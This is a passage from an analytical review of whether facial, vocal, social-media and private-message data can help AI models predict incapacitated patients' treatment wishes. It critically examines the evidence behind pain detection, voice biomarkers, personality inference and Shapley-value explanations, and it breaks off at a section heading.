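For *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients* (2026), Cui, Yuan and colleagues filmed 61 patients in a Beijing intensive care unit after surgery. A nurse and a doctor scored each one-minute video for pain. The best model distinguished severe pain from no pain with 84.7% accuracy and mild pain from no pain with 70.6%. Always answering "no pain" would have scored about 56% on both. The nurse and doctor's scores were based partly on facial expression, along with body movement, muscle tension and sounds, so some of the agreement is circular. The researchers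 also used the same 61 patients to choose the most informative facial movements and to test them, which tends to overstate accuracy on new patients.

Tarkhan and colleagues avoided the circularity by using patients' own pain ratings. They tested their system on 50 alert patients in a recovery room in Babol, Iran, and its scores correlated with the patients' ratings at 0.74. But it recognised only 44% of cases of severe pain and rated the rest as milder. The researchers also excluded three patients who were probably among those in the most pain, because they needed opioids during the half-hour test.

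All these people could have told a nurse that they were in pain. Cui and colleagues excluded patients with breathing tubes, deep sedation, paralysis, dementia or delirium, the patients for whom a hospital would most want such software. *Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)* reports that, in critically ill patients who could not communicate, the device detected close to 80% of cases of pain and correctly identified about 70% of cases without pain. If 30 of 100 such patients were in pain, the device would detect 24 and miss 6. It would also raise false alarms for 21 of the other 70, so nearly half of its alarms would be wrong.

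Nursing homes already use PainChek on a large scale. This phone and tablet app scans the face for three seconds to help assess pain. *Pain in people with dementia* draws on more than 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The app automatically checks for nine facial signs, and a member of staff fills in a checklist of 33 others, such as moaning or guarding a part of the body.

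*Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) compared PainChek with PAINAD, a scale that observers fill in without software, in 63 London patients with dementia. Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.79 after the patients moved but at 0.53 at rest. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients, whereas 86% of PainChek assessments indicated none. Neither scale uses the patient's own report of pain, so the comparison cannot show which was more accurate.

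In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (2025), Mak, Burack and colleagues compared PainChek with another observer scale in 103 American nursing home residents. The two raters agreed on 92.7% of cases without pain but 69.1% of cases with mild pain. Two of the five authors work for PainChek.

These tools could help staff notice pain they would otherwise miss, which is a good reason to use them. They are only indirectly useful for a model of patient intent. A surrogate may need to know how much a treatment is hurting the patient, just as they need a prognosis, but information about the patient's attitude to pain has to come from other sources.

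### Detecting depression and cognitive decline from voice

An illness that affects mood or thinking can change how much weight a patient's past statement deserves. If a man refused surgery during a severe depression, his family might want to know about the depression. Voice software could in principle find signs of it in an old recording, though it might also reveal an illness he never knew he had.

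Software that detects depression from voice does not always work on new groups of people. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on calls from about 35,000 people. On recordings from general psychiatric interviews, it had an AUROC of about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. On the same set of recordings of pregnant women, it scored 0.51 when measured against one depression questionnaire and 0.65 against another.

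The model failed on the questionnaire that asks more about bodily symptoms such as tiredness, which pregnancy can cause by itself. It seemed to pick up sadness and crying instead. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. They also trained their own model on the pregnant women, but it did no better than chance even on that group.

The same problem could arise in predicting treatment wishes. If researchers take their labels from one question about CPR, a model might learn to recognise a voice that sounds reluctant, then fail when the researchers ask the question differently.

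Voice models have detected cognitive decline more reliably. In *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025) recorded ordinary doctor's visits by 787 New Yorkers aged 55 or over with no dementia diagnosis. About 21% of them did poorly on a cognitive test. The best model identified these patients from sound alone with an AUROC of 0.733, and its AUROC was 0.727 on 179 patients in Chicago.

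Even so, only about 30% of the people it flagged in Chicago had an impairment. A family that discounted a patient's recorded refusal because of such a flag would usually be discounting the words of someone with normal cognition. Even a patient who shows impairment on a screening test may still have the capacity to make a particular decision.

Zolnoori's study of home health care measured what speech adds to records, which is closer to the question here. It compared 55 patients who had mild cognitive impairment or early dementia with 59 who did not. The best model using structured records alone had an AUROC of 0.797, and adding speech and measures of the conversation raised this to 0.902. This is a large gain, but the analysis was exploratory, the sample was small, and Zolnoori has not yet tested the final model on separate patients.

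The speech data included the patients' words as well as the sound of their voices, so the study can't show how much the sound contributed. The words may well account for much of the gain. *Decoding disparities* cites research in which up to half of the risk factors that patients and home care nurses discussed were missing from the record. A recording adds that information even if the software ignores tone.

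Patients' speech alone gave a score of 0.759, and adding the nurses' speech and the pattern of the conversation raised it to 0.865. One sign of impairment was that the nurse dominated the conversation. Nurses who suspect a memory problem may explain more and wait less. A similar model trained to predict treatment wishes might partly learn from how doctors talk when they expect a refusal. Its predictions would then reflect the doctor's guess but appear to come from the patient's voice.

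Two other studies of recorded conversations with patients had very different results. AMIA's *Using Conversational Signals for Acute Care Risk Stratification* (2026) reports that the words and sound of follow-up phone calls predicted which of 174 home care patients would need hospital care within 30 days, with an AUROC of 0.85. It gives no result for the words alone. In *Using voice recognition and machine learning techniques for detecting patient‐reported outcomes*, researchers tried to detect five symptoms from conversations between palliative care patients and staff. The F1 score was below 0.5 for every symptom, which the researchers considered inadequate.

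### A study of patients talking about their care

One small study has applied face, voice and language models to patients describing how they and their doctors made decisions. For *Machine Learning–Based Audiovisual Phenotyping for Measuring Communication, Shared Decision-Making, and Trust* (*JMIR Formative Research*, 2026), Khaikin, Tiruvadi and colleagues recruited 24 adults with depression who had recently seen a primary care doctor. The participants gave a recorded video interview and filled in questionnaires about how much they had shared in decisions, how hard the doctor had tried to involve them, and how much they trusted the doctor.

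The researchers could analyse only six of the 24 interviews, because in the others the interviewer and participant appeared on screen together or the video was too poor. From each of the six, they chose two clips of 14 to 58 seconds, one about a good experience and one about a bad one. Three models from Hume AI, a company that sells emotion recognition software, analysed the face, the tone of voice and the transcript. For each of these, the researchers listed the three strongest emotions and judged whether these emotions fitted the questionnaire answers.

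Tone of voice matched participants' reported experiences best, and facial expression matched them worst. Four participants had reported good experiences overall, but for three of them the software detected negative or neutral emotions, such as distress or confusion, in the clip about a good experience. One man had reported a bad experience, but the face model ranked amusement, joy and satisfaction as his top three emotions in both clips.

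Khaikin and colleagues suggest that patients may say they are satisfied because they feel less powerful than the doctor or want to please, and that nonverbal signals could reveal this. That may be true of some patients. But the study treats agreement between the voice model and the questionnaires as a sign that the model works, and disagreement as a sign that the questionnaires miss something, so almost any result would support the software. To find out which is right when the two disagree, researchers would need a third source of evidence, such as whether the patient later changed doctors or stopped the treatment.

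The study had six participants, so the ranking of voice above face could also be luck. Depression can reduce facial movement, which may have put the face model at a disadvantage. Three authors have worked for Hume AI. The study is best seen as a trial run of the method, and it did not use the software to predict what treatment anyone wanted.

### Do faces reveal emotions?

Classifying the man as amused while he described a bad experience could be one product's error, or it could be an example of a more general problem that psychologists have debated for decades. The older view, which Paul Ekman did most to popularise, is that people everywhere express a few basic emotions with the same facial movements. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who had started out with different opinions, published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence.

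The 2019 review "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" examined whether an emotion reliably produces a particular expression, whether that expression is specific to the emotion, and whether both hold across cultures and situations. It found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating or having a stomach ache. The review concluded that nobody can confidently infer what a person feels from facial movements alone. European lawmakers later cited similar concerns when they restricted emotion recognition at work and in schools.

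Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner took a more optimistic view in the same journal. They argued that researchers had focused too much on six emotions and one standard expression for each. In their view, people express more than twenty states through many combinations of face, voice and posture, so expressions could still be informative even if anger is only weakly linked to one kind of scowl.

Cowen and colleagues then used machine learning to look for patterns in about six million online videos from 144 countries. They reported in *Nature* in 2021 that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world, such as weddings or fireworks. Barrett replied that the software had learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, and that nobody knew what the people in the videos had felt. Cowen later founded Hume AI, whose models Khaikin and colleagues used.

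Later studies have not settled the matter, partly because they measure different things. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that had recorded people's emotions and facial expressions. They found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the expected expression. Brooks and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate expressions from photographs and say what the expressions meant. They identified 28 kinds of expression, 21 of which had much the same meaning in every country.

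These results are compatible, because people in different countries may agree that a face looks sad while the person behind it feels something else. The first result matters more for a model of patient intent, since what the patient felt is more important than how the patient looked to others. Pain may be easier to detect than most emotions, as Sampson and colleagues describe its facial signs as fairly consistent across conditions. But the feelings that might matter in a conversation about a ventilator, such as resignation, doubt or quiet determination, have no agreed expression that software could look for.

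### What illness does to the signals

Serious illness often changes the faces and voices of the patients whose wishes doctors most need to predict. A breathing tube between the vocal folds prevents normal speech, and the tape that holds it covers part of the face. Muscle-paralysing drugs stop all facial movement, but the patient may still feel pain if the sedation is too light. *Artificial intelligence strategies for emotion recognition in cancer pain research* (Cascella, Zarrella and colleagues, 2026) notes that painkillers and sedatives can weaken or hide expressions, and that cultural rules affect how much people show.

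Testing the software on sedated healthy volunteers is not enough. *Cross-spectral fusion of thermal and RGB imaging for objective pain estimation* included a sedated group in a laboratory and warns that the results do not apply to patients on ventilators in intensive care.

Age and disability can be just as misleading. Cui and colleagues show that facial measurements of an old, wrinkled face in mild discomfort can resemble those of a young face in severe pain. A stroke may leave one side of the face drooping and the speech slurred. Parkinson's disease often makes the face still and the voice quiet and monotonous. Software trained to detect conviction in healthy people's voices could therefore classify a woman with Parkinson's as half-hearted when she badly wants every available treatment.

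Software has to recognise a patient's words before it analyses their tone, and it can make errors with accents and dialects. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognition systems got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems are better, but medical conversations remain difficult. Another abstract from the same AMIA session reports typical error rates of 17 to 21% for 35 re-enacted doctor's visits. If the software drops "not" from "I'm not ready to stop", analysing the patient's tone is unlikely to correct the error.

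One remedy is to compare patients with their own earlier recordings instead of with other people. The woman with Parkinson's would then count as half-hearted only if she sounded flatter when talking about the ventilator than about her garden. This requires several recordings made when her illness was at a similar stage, and few patients would have them.

### Does tone add anything once the words are known?

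The closest available test concerns hesitation about everyday behaviour. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,427 short videos collected from 300 people in Canada. Participants answered seven questions, including one about something they had been putting off. Experts marked when participants seemed hesitant or ambivalent, based on their words, voice, face and body language.

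The researchers trained models to find those moments in videos of 75 new people. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the hesitant moments above the others. Random ranking would score about 0.196, the share of the test video that showed hesitation.

| What the model had | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Face | 0.207 |
| Sound of the voice | 0.224 |
| Words | 0.252 |
| Face and words | 0.248 |
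| Sound and words | 0.261 |
| Face, sound and words | 0.255 |

Words were the most useful single source. Adding sound improved the score slightly, but adding facial expression did not. A different method of combining all three raised the score to 0.263, but every score in the table is low, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The test may somewhat understate what voice and face can add. The experts could hear what people were saying, so their labels partly reflect the words. They also found the task hard. On a small sample of videos, they agreed only moderately on which moments were hesitant, scoring 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were also fairly simple.

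A newer model does better at the easier task of deciding whether a video contains any hesitation. The model in Gu, Luo and Guo (2026), *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention*, combined words and sound and classified 72.2% of the videos correctly. Labelling every video hesitant would have been correct for 60.6%. The model found 258 of the 318 hesitant videos but also wrongly flagged 86 of the 207 others. Gu and colleagues point out that a pause does not always signal doubt, since people also pause to plan a sentence or keep their turn in a conversation.

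No published study appears to have tested whether tone or facial expression improves the prediction of a treatment choice when a model already has the patient's words. Researchers could test this by recording patients with capacity as they discuss a real decision with a doctor, then asking them privately a week later what they want. They would predict the later answers from the transcripts alone, then add sound, then add video, and compare the results on new patients. The transcripts should include every "um" and the length of each pause. Otherwise the researchers would credit the recording with information that a more careful transcript could have supplied.

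The most interesting patients would be those whose private answer differed from what they had told the doctor. If this was true of 60 out of 400 patients, software that detected 70% of them and correctly cleared 70% of the rest would flag 42 of the 60, but also 102 people who had meant what they said. A doctor who saw the flags the same day could ask all 144 again, but a model that used the recordings years later, after the patients had lost capacity, could not distinguish the 42 from the 102.

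## What can social media and private messages add?

Most people write messages every day, whereas someone has to deliberately record a patient's voice. The legal scholar Pope (2012), in *Facebook can improve surrogate decision making*, saw a use for such material years before anyone proposed a P4.

Social media posts and private messages would be most useful if they contained a direct statement about treatment. Earp and colleagues give the example of John, who e-mailed Jack in 1990 that he was sad Jack's father could not communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to be kept alive like that. John gave his reason as well as his wish, so his family can compare his condition with that of Jack's father. A religious or moral commitment is less direct evidence, because believers differ in how they apply their faith to their own treatment.

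Other digital traces only correlate with treatment preferences. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. Even if most such people did refuse it, a family would learn nothing from this about what their relative valued.

### Where a wish might turn up

Public posts mostly show commitments, such as a faith or a political cause, though a right-to-die case in the news may prompt someone to write what they would want for themselves. Likes and reposts take so little effort that they are weak evidence even of a commitment. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, add that platforms shape users' preferences by choosing what users see. A man who reposts five articles against assisted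 dying may feel strongly about it, or an algorithm may have shown him only that side.

Private messages are more likely than social media posts to contain a direct statement of a patient's wishes, because people discuss things like a parent's last illness with a brother or sister. But in *AI and My Values* (2026), only eight of 20 people said that reading all of a stranger's private messages would mean knowing that person quite well, and one of the eight said it depended on whom the stranger was talking to.

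Browsing and purchase histories rarely contain statements. A search for how long someone can live on a ventilator may come from a frightened patient, a nurse or a novelist. On GeriPal, a podcast about the care of older people, Teva Brender suggested that purchases may show a more private self, while posts may show the person we aspire to be. If a model should follow the patient's values, as Earp and colleagues want, a post about the life she hoped to lead could still matter more than her grocery orders.

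Brender also described a patient whose heart had stopped and whose surrogate hardly knew him. The patient belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, and walked dogs at an animal shelter. These activities suggest that he valued his functional independence, but that is a guess. Some people who love the outdoors would refuse to live in a wheelchair, while others would accept it and ask someone to take them to the park.

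Conversations with chatbots are the newest source. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, totaling 1.24 million messages. Of these, 34.5% contained personal information, mostly about work, education and habits. About 13 messages in every thousand concerned physical health, and about 10 concerned religion. Most of the health messages were probably about ordinary complaints.

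People also rarely tell a chatbot directly who they are or what they like. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a collection of simulated conversations, therefore hides its users' preferences in requests for help with tasks such as e-mails and translations. Some of what people type is not about them. Zaman and Garimella found first-person statements that were part of riddles. Similarly, if a playwright asked for help with a deathbed scene, a character's refusal of treatment could be mistaken for the playwright's own wishes.

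### How much the traces reveal about personality and values

Psychologists have studied what digital traces reveal mainly by using them to predict the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). They compare the predictions with people's questionnaire answers. A meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well without special training, averaging 0.29 from Facebook posts in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023). In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot that asked people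 revealing questions reached 0.44.

A model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with a trait can tell us only a little about an individual. If it guessed whether each person was above or below the median on that trait, it would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of 0.44, it would be right about 65% of the time.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show no obvious improvement. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested three language models on 555 interviews and found only weak agreement with people's own questionnaires. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, used 62,090 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users and sorted people into three levels on each trait. The best accuracy was 61%, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict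 your personality from chat history, study finds*, and longer histories helped.

In chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline in relative terms, which would raise a baseline of 33% to about 48%. Cögendez and colleagues used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and a current model might do better. The subject of the chats would probably still matter, since a request for help with a spreadsheet reveals little about someone's personality.

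Even a model that predicts personality well must then infer the treatment wish from personality, and both steps introduce error. Suppose a model's estimate of a trait correlates at 0.3 with the actual trait, and the trait correlates at 0.2 with wanting a ventilator. If the estimate is related to the wish only through the trait, it correlates with the wish at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A model using that estimate to guess whether each patient was in the half that wanted a ventilator more would be right about 52% of the time.

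Values and beliefs are more closely related to treatment wishes than personality is, and religion is the obvious belief to look for. Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google and YouTube histories from 212 of their Indian participants. A language model predicted religion with an F1 score, averaged over the religious groups, of 0.71 from ChatGPT messages, 0.75 from Google searches and 0.83 from YouTube searches. About 80% of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the participants, always answering "Hindu" would have scored about 0.71, so the ChatGPT messages may have added nothing. The model predicted voting preference less well, scoring 0.52 from ChatGPT messages and 0.29 from YouTube viewing.

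The researchers had removed ChatGPT messages in which users stated their religion, age or family role, to find out what a model could infer from the rest. Engineers building a model of patient intent would keep such messages, which would probably be the most useful.

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) compared how well demographic facts and a person's earlier stated beliefs help models predict that person's other beliefs. Accuracy was moderate overall and highest for subjects such as religion and politics, where demographic facts also helped most. So a model may predict a woman's religious views well partly by using her demographic group, and Sharadin's complaint about judging individuals by their group would apply again.

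*Whose Values?* (2025) found that readers disagree about which values a social media post expresses, and that more than one reading can be valid. A post saying "Dad fought to the very end" may express admiration for his courage or horror at his treatment. A model trained on other people's labels would learn the more popular reading, even if the writer meant the other.

No published study appears to have predicted anyone's treatment choices from social media posts or private messages. The nearest work, by Thiha and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, relied mainly on choices in surveys or scenarios. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their archives and answer questions about treatment. They should then test how well a model predicts those answers from the whole archive, and again after removing every message that mentions illness, dying or care. If accuracy hardly fell, the remaining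 messages would contain information about wishes. A fall to the level of a demographic model would mean that the archive's value lay entirely in a few statements that someone could look up without a model.

### Imitating someone from ten years of messages

One experiment has used the kind of archive that a P4 would need, although it had only one volunteer and no medical questions. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 72,652 private messages, written over about ten years, to build several models that imitated the volunteer. They asked the volunteer and the models 60 questions. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years and five strangers then ranked the unlabelled answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's.

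The friends picked the real answers most often. The strangers, who had read a short profile, ranked some of the imitations above the real person's answers. This is a concern for using such a model for a patient without close relatives, because a doctor who has never met the patient is in the same position as the strangers.

Fine-tuning mostly captured the volunteer's style, while searching the archive for relevant messages did more to capture their opinions. When asked whether they preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones because you meet all kinds of people there, but the model that had only been fine-tuned gave the answer that both had their appeal. The models' answers sometimes differed from each other too. For favourite films, the model that only searched the archive gave action and fantasy, while the one that combined both methods gave mostly science fiction. The way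 a model is built could presumably also change its prediction of a person's views on ventilators.

Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the best model could use. Its answers improved with up to about eight years of messages and then got slightly worse. But they measured this by how many words and phrases the answers shared with the volunteer's own, so the result mainly concerns how the person writes, and a model could match the phrasing better while still getting the opinion wrong. The underlying model was also small, with seven billion parameters, and larger ones might imitate people better.

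### Do people mean what they post?

Several critics of the P4 argue that social media does not reliably show a person's real values. Rahimzadeh observes that many users post only what they want others to see of their lives. Gligorov and Randall add that fear of judgement affects what people say in public, especially when they are not thinking about the end of life. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues imagine a mother on a ventilator whose kidneys are failing. A model predicts from her data that she would want dialysis, but her children know that she liked to appear happy to her friends and that her life had got worse since her Facebook posts of three years ago.

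Earp and colleagues accept that social media often fails to reflect a person's authentic self, but offer three replies. The first is that some people disclose more online than face to face. They cite research in which people who felt able to express their "true self" on Facebook posted more often and shared more personal and emotional content. A model might therefore be able to estimate from someone's posting habits how well their posts reflect their authentic self.

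That is worth testing, but frequent, emotional posting is at best a clue about the person, and a model would need data on which posts are sincere. Someone can be frank about a divorce and still hide their doubts about God. Authenticity is also hard to measure. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* compares people's ratings of their own personalities with a computer's predictions from their Facebook likes and posts. A gap between the two could mean that the person was pretending on Facebook, that the prediction was poor, or that the person had a flattering view of themselves.

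The second reply is that advance care planning has an audience too. In front of relatives or doctors, people may stress family and religion and play down their wish for freedom. This is a fair point. Eric Widera, a host of GeriPal, admitted that he promises his own doctor things he has no intention of doing. But someone filling in an advance directive is at least answering a question about the care they would want, and knows that doctors may act on the answer. A woman who jokes online that her family should "pull the plug" if she ever takes up golf has not considered what care she would want or that doctors might act on her post. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a similar warning from an ethics committee of Italian anaesthetists and intensive care doctors, that digital traces and recorded conversations cannot automatically count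 as an expressed wish.

The third reply is that engineers can use interviews, questionnaires and health records instead, and that patients can exclude their social media. This defends the P4 as a whole but gives up using the posts. It also fails for the patients who most need help. When a patient never gave consent, one option Earp and colleagues suggest is to use only public information, such as blogs and social media activity, so the model would depend on the material the critics trust least.

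The replies show that curated posts are no reason to abandon personal prediction, but not that anyone can separate sincere posts from the rest. Private messages reduce this problem without removing it, because people also adjust what they write for a single reader, such as their mother.

Even sincere posts may not predict what someone would want after an illness or injury. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues point out that someone may consistently post that they would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal injury, although many people who suffer one find life better than they expected. A model that accurately reflected those posts would repeat the person's mistake, as would an advance directive based on the same belief.

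### What did Alice want?

Marchegiani's case of Alice shows how a private archive can mislead. A car crash has left Alice unconscious and brain-damaged. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed, and she left no advance directive. In one version, she had told a close friend in a message a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than such a condition. Her family would only need to read that message. In another version, the archive contains nothing relevant, but a model would still produce an answer from what it had learned about other people.

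In the third version, Alice keeps telling her family that withdrawing life support is a sin, as her church teaches, while confiding her doubts to a friend. To compare rules for weighing these statements, suppose the archive contains 200 statements of the church's view and four expressions of doubt, all to the friend. Ten of the 200 date from the last six months, when the doubts began, and six of those ten are private messages to her family.

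| Which statements count | Church's view | Doubts | Share for the church's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 4 | 98% |
| Last six months | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Private messages from the last six months | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Messages to her family | All | 0 | 100% |
| Messages to the friend since the doubts began | 0 | 4 | 0% |

A fine-tuned model tends to favour the most frequent view, so it would predict that Alice wants to stay on life support. Giving recent statements more weight would bring the prediction closer to her current wishes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that does this with ChatGPT histories, using at most a person's 100 most recent conversations and favouring the newer ones. For Alice, this would discard most of the old statements, but some of the remaining ones would still repeat the church's view, because she kept repeating it while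 she doubted it.

Weighting by source works only if the engineers already know which source to believe. If they give private messages more weight, the system still predicts that Alice held the church's view. Giving what she told friends more weight than what she told family reverses the prediction, but only because someone has assumed that she was more honest with her friend.

In Marchegiani's story, the woman hid her doubts from her family because she feared their judgement. A real archive would not include that explanation. A woman could have written the same messages if she believed what she told her family and voiced doubts only to please a sceptical friend. She might also have been sincere with both, on different days. Counting, dating and sorting the messages cannot show which of these is true.

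The details might provide better evidence. If Alice had asked the friend not to tell her mother, or had quietly stopped going to church, her doubts would look more serious. A language model could detect such details if it were given both conversations, with names and dates. Even then, Alice could doubt that withdrawing life support is a sin without wanting doctors to withdraw her own. She may have given up one belief without yet forming another, in which case a confident prediction in either direction would be wrong.

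### Patients with little or no online record

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect the most relevant data to be sparse for most people. Some patients have never used social media, and others delete their messages or prefer to phone. A man who talked about death only with his wife may have had clearer wishes than someone who posted every day. At 26, S would probably have left many posts and messages, but perhaps few about illness.

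When a patient has left no archive, a language model has only demographic facts, and it may use them badly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had language models predict individuals' survey answers and compared their accuracy with that of a simple table of how people of the same background usually answer. On an American social survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and no language model beat it. On an international survey of values, the models scored between 13.9 and 21.8 percentage points lower than the table. For a patient without an archive, a hospital would therefore probably do better with a statistical model such as the PPP than with a P4 that has no personal data.

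People who have an archive may also be treated unequally. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the accuracy of personality predictions from social media varies between demographic groups. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the language model placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. It treated an interest in modern technology as a sign of youth, even in an older user of 3D modelling software. It also classified 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked technical questions.

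A hospital could use its records to correct errors about a patient's age and sex, but not a similar assumption about something missing from the chart, such as how much a 70-year-old engineer minds depending on other people.

David Wendler said on GeriPal that hospitals see more and more patients with no surrogate. These patients may also have had few people to write to, so they may have left few messages. If messages do exist, there may be nobody who can unlock the phone or who knew the patient well enough to recognize a joke.

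## Does combining data make a recommendation easier or harder to interpret?

A recommendation is interpretable when people can see and check the evidence that led to it. Suppose a model predicted that S, the young woman in a vegetative state, would refuse artificial nutrition. Her parents might ask whether the prediction came from her health records or her private messages, and then which messages. If the output included a reason, they might also question whether it was the real one. Researchers use different methods for each question, and a family could get a good answer to one and none to the others.

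### Dividing the credit between data streams

The Shapley value is a common way to measure how much each data stream contributed. In game theory, it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are data streams and the payoff can be accuracy. A stream's Shapley value is how much accuracy rises when that stream is added to those already in use, averaged over every possible order of adding the streams one at a time.

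An invented example with two streams shows the arithmetic.

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither stream | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.68 |
| Messages | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.70 |

Records add 0.08 if they come first and 0.04 if they come after the messages, so their credit is the average, 0.06. Messages add 0.06 if they come first and 0.02 if they come after the records, so their credit is 0.04. The two credits add up to 0.10, the total gain from using both.

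*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula. For stream *j* among *n* streams,

credit of *j* = sum over *S* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is any set of streams that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of streams in it, and *v* is the accuracy with a given set. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the streams in *S* come before *j*. With two streams, the fraction is always one half. For four streams (records, voice, facial video and social media), researchers would need the accuracy of 16 combinations, including the empty one.

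According to *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the method to speech recognition from sound and video, only this method of dividing credit has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total; streams that contribute identically get equal credit; a stream that never changes the payoff gets none; and if researchers add two payoffs together, each stream's credit for the combined payoff is the sum of its credits for the two.

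Those properties make the division fair, but some decisions need a different number. A hospital that already holds the records and is deciding whether to collect messages should look at the 0.02 that messages would add, which is half their Shapley value. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids confusing the two numbers by reporting the overlap between streams separately. In the example, records alone add 0.08, messages alone add 0.06, and the overlap is 0.70 − 0.68 − 0.66 + 0.60 = −0.04. The overlap is negative because the streams partly repeat each other. The ordinary Shapley value splits the overlap equally between the streams, which again gives 0.06 for records and 0.04 for messages but hides the repetition.

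A single credit for each data stream also doesn't show which errors that stream prevents. When Guo removed procedure data from a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, the share of deaths it correctly predicted fell by 30 percentage points. Removing data on urine and other outputs mainly caused false alarms. A hospital predicting treatment wishes would want separate credits for preventing wrong predictions of refusal and wrong predictions of consent.

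### Explaining one patient's prediction

The 0.06 and 0.04 are averages over everyone in the test, so we can learn almost nothing about S from them. Adding messages to records raised accuracy by two percentage points. Messages might have corrected the predictions for two patients in a hundred, or corrected ten and made eight correct ones wrong. S could be among the ten, the eight or the rest. We also can't tell from the averages whether her messages pushed the prediction towards refusal or towards treatment.

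To explain a single prediction, researchers calculate Shapley values from the model's output for that patient instead of its accuracy. In an invented example, a man's chart and messages both describe the same bad conversation with a doctor. A model that counts the conversation twice lowers its estimate of the chance that he wants resuscitation from 0.60 to 0.27. The Shapley values assign half of the drop to each source, about −0.16. This correctly describes the model's calculation, but his family would see two independent pieces of evidence agreeing when both describe one conversation.

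Some credit may even go to missing data, because software that calculates contributions has to replace a missing stream with something, such as the average value for other patients, and can then credit the replacement. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured this in a model that predicted which of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid up to four expensive kinds of data, such as spinal fluid tests, and tried five ways of handling the gaps.

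All five gave credit to data the model had never received. This credit made up 12 to 23% of the total, and 28 to 45% when all four kinds of data were missing. The share was lowest when the model also received a marker for what was missing. The same mistake could happen when a model predicts the wishes of a man who never used social media. If the explanation listed "social media" as a reason for predicting refusal, his family might wonder whether he had an account they didn't know about.

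Kamalov also had four language models turn the credits into 51,200 written reports. Without special instructions, the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) mentioned missing data in 48% of cases. Listing the missing data in the instructions raised this to 88%. The reports were much less reliable on whether obtaining a missing test would change the prediction, with correct statements in only 27 to 41% of cases. When Kamalov added software that checked each claim against the prediction model, accuracy rose to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. A family deciding whether to unlock a patient's phone would need to know whether the data on it would change the prediction.

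Knowing which data stream most influenced a model does not show whether the model used it sensibly. Hasić and colleagues illustrate this with a model that diagnosed a collapsed lung although the written report ruled it out. The X-ray received 87% of the credit for the diagnosis, which could have been reasonable. The researchers then searched for small changes to the input that would change the diagnosis, and found that removing a tube from the image did. The model had learned to associate the tube with a collapsed lung.

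Engineers could do something similar with a patient's archive by deleting one message at a time and checking whether the prediction changes. If deleting a joke about golf turned a predicted refusal into consent, the family would know not to trust the prediction.

### Showing the family the patient's own words

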